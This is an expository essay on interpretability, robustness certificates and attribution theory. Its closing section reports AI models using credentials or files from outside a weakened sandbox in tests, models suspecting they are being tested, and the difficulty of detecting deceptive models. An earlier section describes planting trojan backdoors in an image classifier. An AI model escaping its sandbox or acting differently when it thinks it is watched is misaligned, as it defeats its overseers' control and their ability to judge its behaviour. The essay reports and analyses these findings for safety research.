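This method searches for patches that change the network's answer on photographs of the original class, which helps when two classes are alike. When the researchers tried to make the network mistake Indian elephants for African elephants, they got no useful ideas from a method inspired by activation atlases, because the two classes share many features.

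### How many attempts lie behind a success?

Casper and colleagues tried up to ten natural photographs for nearly every attack of this kind. They tested each chosen photograph on 50 images and printed the six where it raised confidence in the target class most. They disclose this and call their evaluation a proof of concept, but the selection makes it hard to judge how well the attacks work, because a photograph that fooled the network on only six images could produce the same display as one that fooled it on all 50.

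Trying several objects also makes a lucky success more likely. Suppose that any pasted photograph has a 5% chance of producing the target class for reasons unrelated to the researcher's theory. The chance that at least one of ten will do so is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

A success on the first attempt would be better evidence for the theory than one success in ten attempts. A lucky success may be more likely with similar classes, such as bees and flies, than with unrelated ones.

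Carter and colleagues write that some comparisons between classes don't yield a working patch, and that many pictures in an atlas have little or no effect. Without a count, readers can't tell whether the baseball was one success in three comparisons or one in 300. The test on 1,000 photographs is good evidence that the chosen objects work, but it doesn't measure how often an atlas leads to a working prediction.

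Researchers have more reason to report that adding a baseball to an image of a whale makes a network label it a shark than to report that a month of studying maps of the network's features turned up nothing. If failed searches mostly go unpublished, the published examples will make the tools look more reliable than they are. Some successes may also be missing, since a company that finds and repairs a fault may never announce it. Published examples can show that a tool sometimes works, but estimating how often it works requires testing it against a list of faults chosen in advance.

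### Twelve planted faults

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) note in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* that interpretability tools have identified comparatively few previously unknown bugs. They planted a set of known faults, called trojans, in a ResNet-50 by training it on some images with deliberately wrong labels. The network learned to give a particular wrong answer whenever a trigger appeared.

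There were four faults of each type:

- A small patch, such as a smiley face that makes any image a "bullfrog".
- A style applied to the whole image, such as a jellybean texture that makes a piggy bank a "ruler".
- An ordinary object, such as a fork that makes any image a "cicada".

Patch and style triggers worked on 82% to 100% of images, and ordinary-object triggers worked on 31% to 43%. The network's accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points. A standard test set would show that small drop but not its causes.

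The researchers first tested 16 attribution methods on images that contained a patch trigger. A good attribution map should highlight the patch, since the patch causes the wrong answer. Most methods struggled to do better than an edge detector. The test was also unusually favourable, because someone looking for an unknown fault would not have images containing the trigger.

The researchers then tested nine methods that generate images from scratch, seven from earlier work and two new. Each method produced 100 images per fault, and they kept the ten that scored best by the method's own measure. Participants saw these ten images and chose the trigger from eight options. Each method had its own group of 100 participants, and another 100 saw the images from all nine methods. The table includes the better version of each kind of feature visualisation, with percentages averaged over the four faults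 of each type.

| Method | Patches | Styles | Ordinary objects | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Feature visualisation of earlier units | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| Feature visualisation of the wrong class | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| TABOR, designed to recover trojans | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Patches optimised pixel by pixel | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
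| Patches made by changing a generator's activations | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Patches made by retraining the generator (new) | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| Natural photographs similar to those patches (new) | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine methods together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

The best single method, the one that had suggested the traffic light, identified ordinary objects well but did no better than chance on styles. Showing people the images from every method raised the overall figure by only two points, which was not statistically significant. On styles, people who saw all the images did worse than chance, so the images may have pointed them towards wrong options.

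Feature visualisation worked better when applied to the wrong class itself than to the earlier units that contribute most to it. Casper and colleagues suggest that a network usually recognises a trigger through a pattern across many units, and that pictures of individual units also show much that is unrelated to the fault. The two versions of feature visualisation that adjust waves, as *Feature Visualization* does, averaged only 12%.

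In some ways this was easier than a real investigation, because the methods received the wrong class as a starting point and the correct trigger was always among the eight options. Casper and colleagues add that trojans create unusually strong associations, so real faults may be harder to find. But participants could only look at the pictures, and a researcher who could test each guess on the network would probably do better. The benchmark also has only twelve faults, and different triggers or answer options could change the ranking. For these reasons, Casper and colleagues don't treat a low score as strong evidence that a tool is useless.

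People were also better judges than an automatic system. When CLIP answered the same questions using the method that helped people most, it gave the correct trigger an average probability of only 6%, which made that method look like the worst.

### What remains after finding a fault

A confirmed prediction shows that a network has a particular fault, but not how many others it has. An investigator who finds six faults can't tell from those alone whether the network has six or twelve. In the benchmark, the researchers knew the total only because they had planted the faults.

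A failed search is also weak evidence that a network has no flaw. When patches were made by changing the generator's activations, 98% of participants identified the fork, but only 1% did when patches were made by retraining the same kind of generator. The retraining method did better on several other triggers, but someone who used only that method could easily have concluded that the network had no problem with forks.

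An activation atlas can show only activations that occur in the photographs used to make it. Carter and colleagues also warn that it doesn't help much with new combinations of features. Inspecting individual units can miss information that the model spreads over many of them. OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP often recognises photographs taken in San Francisco, but could not find a San Francisco unit or any clear combination of units such as "California" and "city".

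Even a successful repair may leave the model another way to make the same mistake. When Żukowska and colleagues extracted circuits for the same class from different samples of images, two circuits typically shared 60% to 80% of the connections that appeared in either. They think the model has several overlapping ways to do the same thing. After their correction for large text, the attacker's class was still among the model's top five answers for 8.1% of images, down from 68.0%.

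The model can also have a separate weakness on the same image. In *Pixels still beat text*, Fort put a sticker reading "BIRD" on a picture of a dog, and CLIP classified it as a bird. He then changed the pixels slightly with an ordinary adversarial attack, and CLIP classified the same picture as a frog. Putting the sticker on a picture of a real bird made CLIP more likely to answer "bird", but did not make that answer harder to change with a pixel attack.

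## What does each field accept as grounds for trusting a network?

In *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) take their definition of trust from the car and aircraft industries. They want neural networks to have both certification and explanation. Certification means that before a product goes on sale, the manufacturer has to demonstrate to an authority that it works correctly and safely. Explanation means that if the product later does something unexpected, investigators have to be able to find out why.

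Robustness research mostly works towards certificates and interpretability research towards explanations. A network can have either without the other.

### Worst-case performance

Goodfellow and colleagues made an early, harsh case for judging networks by their worst errors. They wrote that classifiers with excellent test results had not learned "the true underlying concepts" behind the labels. They compared these classifiers to a Potemkin village, a row of fake house fronts, because the classifiers work well on natural images but fail on inputs that almost never occur naturally. They found this especially disappointing because many vision researchers used the distance between two images' activations to measure how different the images look to people. That measure is clearly flawed if two images that look identical can have activations that correspond to different classes.

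People who can recognise a panda still recognise it when every pixel changes by an invisible amount, so a network that fails to do so must be doing something different. This argument doesn't need a theory of concepts. But "fake" is too strong a word for many of these networks, because Ilyas and colleagues later found that fragile patterns help to classify new photographs.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that stronger attacks had broken many defences that once seemed to work. They instead wanted a proof of robustness that would work for ImageNet classifiers. Exact methods of proof had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations.

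Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's internals. It turns any classifier f into a new classifier g:

g(x) = the class that f gives most often to x + noise

The noise is random and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ for each colour value. Let p be the probability that f gives its most common answer to a noisy copy of x. If p is above one half, then g gives that same answer for every image within an L2 distance of

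R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. A normally distributed quantity has a 90% chance of being below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its average, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The worst case in the proof is the classifier f that is easiest to attack among those with p = 0.9. This is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the direction in which the attacker moves the image. Since 90% of the noisy copies fall on the correct side, the boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the image. If the attacker moves the image that far, half of the noisy copies fall on each side, and moving it any further changes g's answer. For every other f with the same p, the attacker has to move the image at least as far, so the guarantee holds for any network design. Nobody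 can enlarge it without knowing more about f than p.

Cohen and colleagues trained classifiers for ImageNet and reported how many test images g labelled correctly with a certificate of a given radius.

| L2 radius | Noise, σ | Correct on ordinary images | Correct and certified within the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 44% | 12% |

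More noise allows larger certificates, but f then has to recognise images through more noise, and ordinary accuracy falls.

### What a certificate leaves out

The guarantee applies to g, and f may be as easy to fool as before. The guarantee also depends on an estimate of p, which nobody can calculate exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues run f on many noisy copies and use a lower bound on p that holds with high confidence. If f gives 1,000 copies the same label, we can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least 0.993. With σ = 0.5, that bound gives a radius of about 1.23, even if the true p is much closer to 1.

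The certified region is a ball in the L2 norm. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes this as a limitation of the usual Gaussian noise and mentions other kinds of noise that give regions of different shapes. The restriction matters greatly for large images. Moving every colour value in a 224-by-224 photograph by one step on the 0-to-255 scale is a change of about 1.5 in the L2 norm. That change is invisible but well outside a certified radius of 0.64. Most rotations, lighting changes and pasted baseballs are outside it too.

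A certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, and the answer may be wrong. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes attacks on smoothed classifiers that look for altered images surrounded by a large region certified as the wrong class. The accuracies in the table above avoid this problem because they count an image only if its certified label is correct. But when a user submits a new photograph, nobody has the correct label to check against.

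Even a correct and certified answer can rest on the wrong evidence, such as the grass around a cow.

### Explanations that survive intervention

Interpretability researchers hope to catch that kind of mistake by looking inside the network. Chris Olah, who worked on *Feature Visualization* and many of the studies that followed it, has made the best-known case for this. According to Evan Hubinger's 2019 summary, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah hopes that developers will be able to audit a model before deploying it and find problems that behavioural tests miss.

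In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah and colleagues explain how to test an auditor's claims. People who understand a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will do. If the prediction fails, they have misunderstood the circuit. Olah's collaborators later went further and wrote the weights for curve detectors by hand, using only their account of how the circuit works. The resulting artificial units also detected curves.

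This standard is attractive because a correct account of a mechanism also applies to untested inputs. Researchers who knew that the pneumonia detector used a metal token to identify the hospital could predict, without collecting X-rays from other hospitals, that it would do worse there.

The main difficulty is that an account of one circuit can pass every test and still leave thousands of other components unexplained, any of which might matter on an unusual input. Researchers also usually run causal tests on ordinary inputs. When Bau and colleagues switched off the snow unit, they learned that the network uses it to recognise ski resorts in photographs, but not what else could activate it. Casper and colleagues note that the tools have so far uncovered comparatively few unknown bugs, which gives sceptics some support. Some tools don't meet the causal standard at all, which is why Geirhos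 and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to form hypotheses, not to confirm them.

### Attributions that can't beat a guess

Attribution methods have faced the most formal criticism. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider people who use attributions to predict the effect of changing an input. A loan applicant may want to know whether a higher credit score would help, or a doctor whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

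They study methods that meet two conditions:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over a set of reference inputs, called the baseline.
- Linearity: if the model simply adds up a separate function of each input, then each input's attribution depends only on its own function.

Both sound reasonable, and two of the most popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, satisfy them.

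Suppose two models each take a single input, which is 3 for the applicant and 0 for the reference. Both models output 6 for the applicant and 1 for the reference. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the difference in outputs, so it is 6 − 1 = 5 in both cases. Model A's output rises in a straight line from 1 to 6 and keeps rising. Model B's output climbs to 7 when the input is 2, then falls through 6 when the input is 3. A slightly higher value would therefore help the applicant under model A but hurt them under model B, even though the attributions are the same.

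Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen for any such question about a model's behaviour near an input, as long as the range of possible models is rich enough, which it is for ordinary neural networks. Let sensitivity be the probability of detecting an effect that exists, and specificity the probability of reporting no effect when there is none, each for the least favourable model. Then any rule that uses only these attributions satisfies

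specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so it already reaches this limit.

Like the theorem about feature visualisation, this is a worst-case result, and attributions might work better on real networks. To check, the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain derivatives and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tables of numbers, but no method did noticeably better than guessing on images. The image experiments treated every pixel as a separate input, though people who look at an attribution map usually care about whole regions. The theorem extends to groups of inputs, but the experiments don't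 measure how often a map misleads people about an object.

The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, whose behaviour these methods recover exactly. Derivatives are also reliable for very small changes to the input, though SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail even for these changes because they depend on a distant baseline.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest a cruder alternative, which is to change the input many times and see what the model does. Suppose that the output can't change faster than a rate L, and someone wants to detect an effect of at least ε when one input changes by up to δ. With n random trials, the chance of detecting it is at least

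1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

If L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each trial has a 40% chance of success, and five trials raise the chance of at least one success to 92%. For ten inputs that change together, such as the pixels of a small watermark, a detection rate above 90% takes about 20,000 trials. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so 20 inputs would take roughly 200 million for the same detection rate. Testing the model directly is therefore a good way to check a specific suspicion, but it can't cover every change to a photograph.

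Correlated inputs cause a further problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a software-checked proof that no ranking of such inputs by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose income and spending nearly always rise together, and two equally accurate models exist, one relying mostly on income and the other on spending. A faithful ranking puts income first for one model and spending first for the other, but a stable ranking has to give the same order for both, and a complete one can't declare a tie. Neighbouring pixels are usually correlated too, so retraining a network can change a map that ranks them, even if the network's accuracy stays the same.

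### Proofs that use a mechanism

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to satisfy both fields by turning an explanation of a network into a proof of its accuracy. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy.

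The networks give each number some attention and copy the numbers they attend to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4. If the two largest numbers are 30 and 31, then 31 gets about 77% of their combined attention, and the network outputs 31.

With four numbers there are only 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so one can prove a network's accuracy by running it on all of them. A shorter proof uses the explanation to avoid most of this computation. Where the explanation doesn't determine what some part of the network does, the proof assumes the value that would hurt accuracy most. A poor explanation leaves more to these assumptions, so the guarantee is weaker.

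| How the proof works | Approximate number of operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Separate the attention, the copying and a direct path through the network | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The last row shows the best average result among many proofs of that type. These proofs cover every possible input, while smoothing covers only the area around a few. They also give an unusually objective test of an explanation. Gross and colleagues found that, among proofs of the same length, the guarantees were better for networks that more closely fitted a simplified description of attention.

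However, small errors add up quickly. Gross and colleagues could replace the whole attention calculation with a simple approximation and lose little. When they approximated each of the four matrices behind it separately, they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way, which made the guarantee worthless even though the actual error was far smaller. An adversarial perturbation is dangerous because many small effects add up in the same direction. A proof has to allow for its own errors doing the same unless someone can explain why they don't, and the researchers suspect that often no short explanation exists.

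They acknowledge that their networks have one layer and do a toy task, and that the proofs led to no new kinds of insight. Moving to photographs would raise another problem, because nobody can define "this image shows a cat" exactly, as one can define the largest of four numbers. A proof about all possible images would therefore have nothing to compare the network's answers with.

### Circuits with guarantees

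It is easier to prove something about the explanation itself. Researchers usually check a circuit by fixing the rest of the network at constant values and comparing its output with that of the full network on a sample of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, require the two to agree throughout a region:

‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z within ε of the chosen inputs

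Here f_G is the full network, f_C is the circuit, and δ is the largest difference they allow. They join a copy of the circuit to the network, give both the same input, and use verification software to bound the difference between the outputs. They report that infinitesimal perturbations can break the agreement for circuits chosen using samples. They can also require the circuit to keep working when the values outside it vary, not just when those values are fixed at one arbitrary constant.

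One of their toy examples shows why even perfect agreement between a circuit and a network doesn't establish how the network works. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six components. It combines their outputs with "exclusive or", which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1, and the result always equals x₂. One component outputs x₂. Two others output x₁ and "x₁ exclusive or x₂", which also combine to give x₂. So two circuits with no component in common match the network on every input.

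The example also shows that researchers can misjudge which components a circuit needs if they switch off only one at a time. In one circuit of three components, removing any single component breaks the agreement. Yet two of the three only cancel each other, so removing both leaves a circuit that works perfectly.

A circuit can also depend too much on the photographs that researchers used to find it. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address this by applying randomised smoothing to the collection of photographs. To find the circuit for "crocodile", they delete each crocodile photograph with probability p_del, run an existing circuit-finding method on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. They keep a component if they can be confident that its chance of selection exceeds a threshold τ. With 99.9% confidence, that decision then stays the same after any r additions,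 deletions or replacements of photographs, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p_del), rounded down

The main settings for images are τ = 0.95 and p_del = 0.6. The formula gives log(0.55)/log(0.6) = 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change to one photograph. Larger collections allow guarantees that cover up to 59 changes.

On ImageNet, the certified circuits contained 34% of the network's components and correctly classified 95% of images of their own class. The ordinary method needed 70% of the components to reach 83%, and the full network reached 78%. On ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs, the full network classified 7% correctly, while the certified circuits classified 94% correctly.

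Anani and colleagues take this as evidence that the circuits capture the concept better. But each circuit was tested only on images of its own class, so a circuit that labelled everything "crocodile" would have scored 100%. And where a circuit succeeds but the full network fails, the network must be doing something else, so the circuit is a doubtful explanation of it. Anani and colleagues themselves warn against treating a certified circuit as a complete account of a model's behaviour. Their guarantee covers changes to the collection of photographs, while that of Hadad and colleagues covers changes to the input. The verification software that Hadad and colleagues use has so far limited them to small networks and images.

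### Do errors show that a concept is missing?

The Potemkin village comparison assumes that a network's strange errors reveal what it has failed to learn. The philosopher Cameron Buckner questions this in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020). He cites evidence that networks may respond to patterns that predict the label but make no sense to people. Such a pattern might be a real regularity that science could study, or an artefact of the way networks process images, much as lens flare is an artefact of a camera's lens. Someone who understands lenses can learn from the flare where the light came from, even though the flare isn't an object in the scene. Buckner thinks researchers can't say what the errors reveal until they can tell artefacts from real regularities.

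He connects this with a puzzle by Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green and first observed before some future date, or if it is blue and not observed before then. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, so the observations alone don't show which description will fit emeralds first seen after that date. Similarly, a fragile pattern and a visible shape may both fit all the training photographs. People prefer the shape, but they need a reason beyond the data to expect it to be the better guide.

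In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone gives a different reply to the argument that a network's errors show it lacks a concept. He distinguishes what a system knows from what it does under its particular limits. Human eyes can't register many of the changes that fool a network, while the network receives the exact value of every pixel. People might therefore owe some of their robustness to poor eyesight rather than to a better concept. A fair comparison would give both the same limits, as Elsayed and colleagues tried to do by adding an imitation of the retina to their networks.

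Firestone's point weakens the conclusion that the network has no concept of a panda. Probes give it some support, since they sometimes find the right answer inside a language model that gives the wrong one. But neither his argument nor the philosopher's makes the network safer to use. A self-driving car that has the concept of a stop sign but drives past one without stopping has still failed, and an attacker can exploit a fragile pattern whether it is an artefact or a real regularity.

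### What developers rely on

Developers of language models have to act before these questions are settled, and they have no certificate that covers everything a user might type. They combine several kinds of imperfect evidence, and they now expect interpretability to add less than they once did.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. The team tested whether sparse autoencoder (SAE) features help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike the training examples. Ordinary linear probes on the model's activations did better, and training the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team gave SAE research a lower priority, though it still considered SAEs useful for exploring a model when researchers don't know what to look for. The main test covered only one task, and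 it favoured probes because the researchers already knew what they wanted to detect. The probes Google has since developed for Gemini also have weaknesses, particularly against attacks spread over a conversation.

Neel Nanda, who leads the team, drew a broader conclusion two months later in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He argues that looking inside a model won't provide a dependable safeguard against deception, because the tools make errors that are hard to measure and a search that finds no deception can't establish that there is none. He doesn't think tests of behaviour can be highly reliable either, so he recommends interpretability as one layer of defence among several.

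The value of adding another check depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the existing ones. Suppose that behavioural tests miss 10% of dangerous models and an internal check misses 20%. If the failures are independent, only 2% get past both. If that 10% pass the behavioural tests by deception and all of them also fool the internal check, 10% still get through and the internal check adds nothing. Nobody has measured how much these failures overlap for real deceptive models.

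Anthropic's recent documents show how a developer weighs such evidence. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The company based the change on behaviour, citing incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, kept the rating at "low" and referred to an earlier document for the argument.

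Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rests its case on eight claims. One is that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice. The support for this claim includes experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, an examination of the actual training process and an assessment of the model's alignment. None of the claims is that researchers understand how the model works. Anthropic also says the argument could fail if models have stronger hidden abilities or recognise tests more often than the company believes, or if they change suddenly as they grow.

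The last of these became more pressing with the next release. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. It again rated the risk as low, based on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and interpretability research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card, the blogger thezvi tentatively agrees with the rating but complains that such judgements rest on "vibes", because nobody says in advance which result would change them.

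In one of the tests, Anthropic put its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine them. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The newest model may have become better at respecting limits, or it may more often have treated the scenario as a test. The percentages don't distinguish between these explanations. Internal evidence would help if a probe could reliably read from the activations whether a model treats a situation as a test. Researchers would need to check such a probe for the problem that Kumar found with deception probes, which may have detected the instruction to lie instead of an intention to deceive.
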